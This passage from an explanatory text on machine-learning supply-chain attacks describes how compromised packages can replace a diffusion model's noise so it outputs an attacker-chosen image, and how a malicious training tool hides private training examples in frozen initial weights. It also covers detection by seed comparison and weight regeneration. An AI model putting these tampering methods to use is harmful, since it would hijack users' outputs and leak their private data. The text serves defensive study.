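For libraries, a reproducible build gives stronger evidence. If independent people compile the same source code and get identical files, a user can be fairly sure that the published file contains that code and nothing else. This would expose the tampered precompiled library that Grosse and colleagues imagined, unless the attacker had also changed the public source code. Most trained models have no practical equivalent, because rounding differences make identical weights rare even between training runs that nobody has tampered with.

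### Compromised generators and training tools

Attackers sometimes compromise the software that researchers use to train neural networks. Arif and colleagues cite a 2022 incident in which attackers compromised a package that PyTorch depends on and could steal SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. As in the LiteLLM attacks of 2026, the attackers wanted credentials and were not trying to make anyone's neural network worse. But code that can read a user's keys can usually also replace the function that draws the initial weights.

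*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) replaced such a function, but in image generation instead of training. Programs such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. In the experiment, a malicious package made the random number function return noise that the attacker had chosen. If the user entered a prompt that the attacker had anticipated, the program produced exactly the attacker's picture. This worked in all 100 trials, and the model file did not change.

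With other prompts, the attacker had much less control. The results' similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22 to 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated noise.

You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable by existing checks, which is fair for checks that examine only the model, the prompt or the picture. But a user could expose it by requesting noise with two different seeds, because the malicious code would return the same numbers both times unless it detected the test.

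The proposed defence uses unpredictable random numbers from a quantum device. In tests, this removed the attacker's control because the program took its noise directly from the device and bypassed the tampered function. Ordinary random numbers from a clean source would presumably have worked too. No seed can reproduce quantum numbers, which is a disadvantage for initial weights because a client could not regenerate the weights and would have to trust whoever operated the device.

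A malicious training tool can also use initial weights to steal data. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built one that looks like a convenient open-source package. When it sets up the network, it writes some of the user's private training examples into selected weights and blocks their gradients, so training never overwrites them. Training adjusts the other weights to compensate. The attacker needs no connection to the user's computer and can recover the examples from the finished model once the user publishes or shares it.

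The attacker recovered almost perfect copies of digits, photographs and celebrities' faces in less than a second. These copies survived fine-tuning and compression better than those from earlier methods of this kind. In a user study, 93.3% of participants did not notice the malicious code.

Regenerating the initial weights from a seed with separate software should expose this tool, because the tool writes the data before training begins. A user who has only the tool's own output can save the weights at the start and compare them with the finished model, since the blocked weights stay exactly the same. Dead neurons also leave weights unchanged, so the user would still have to find out why those weights did not change.
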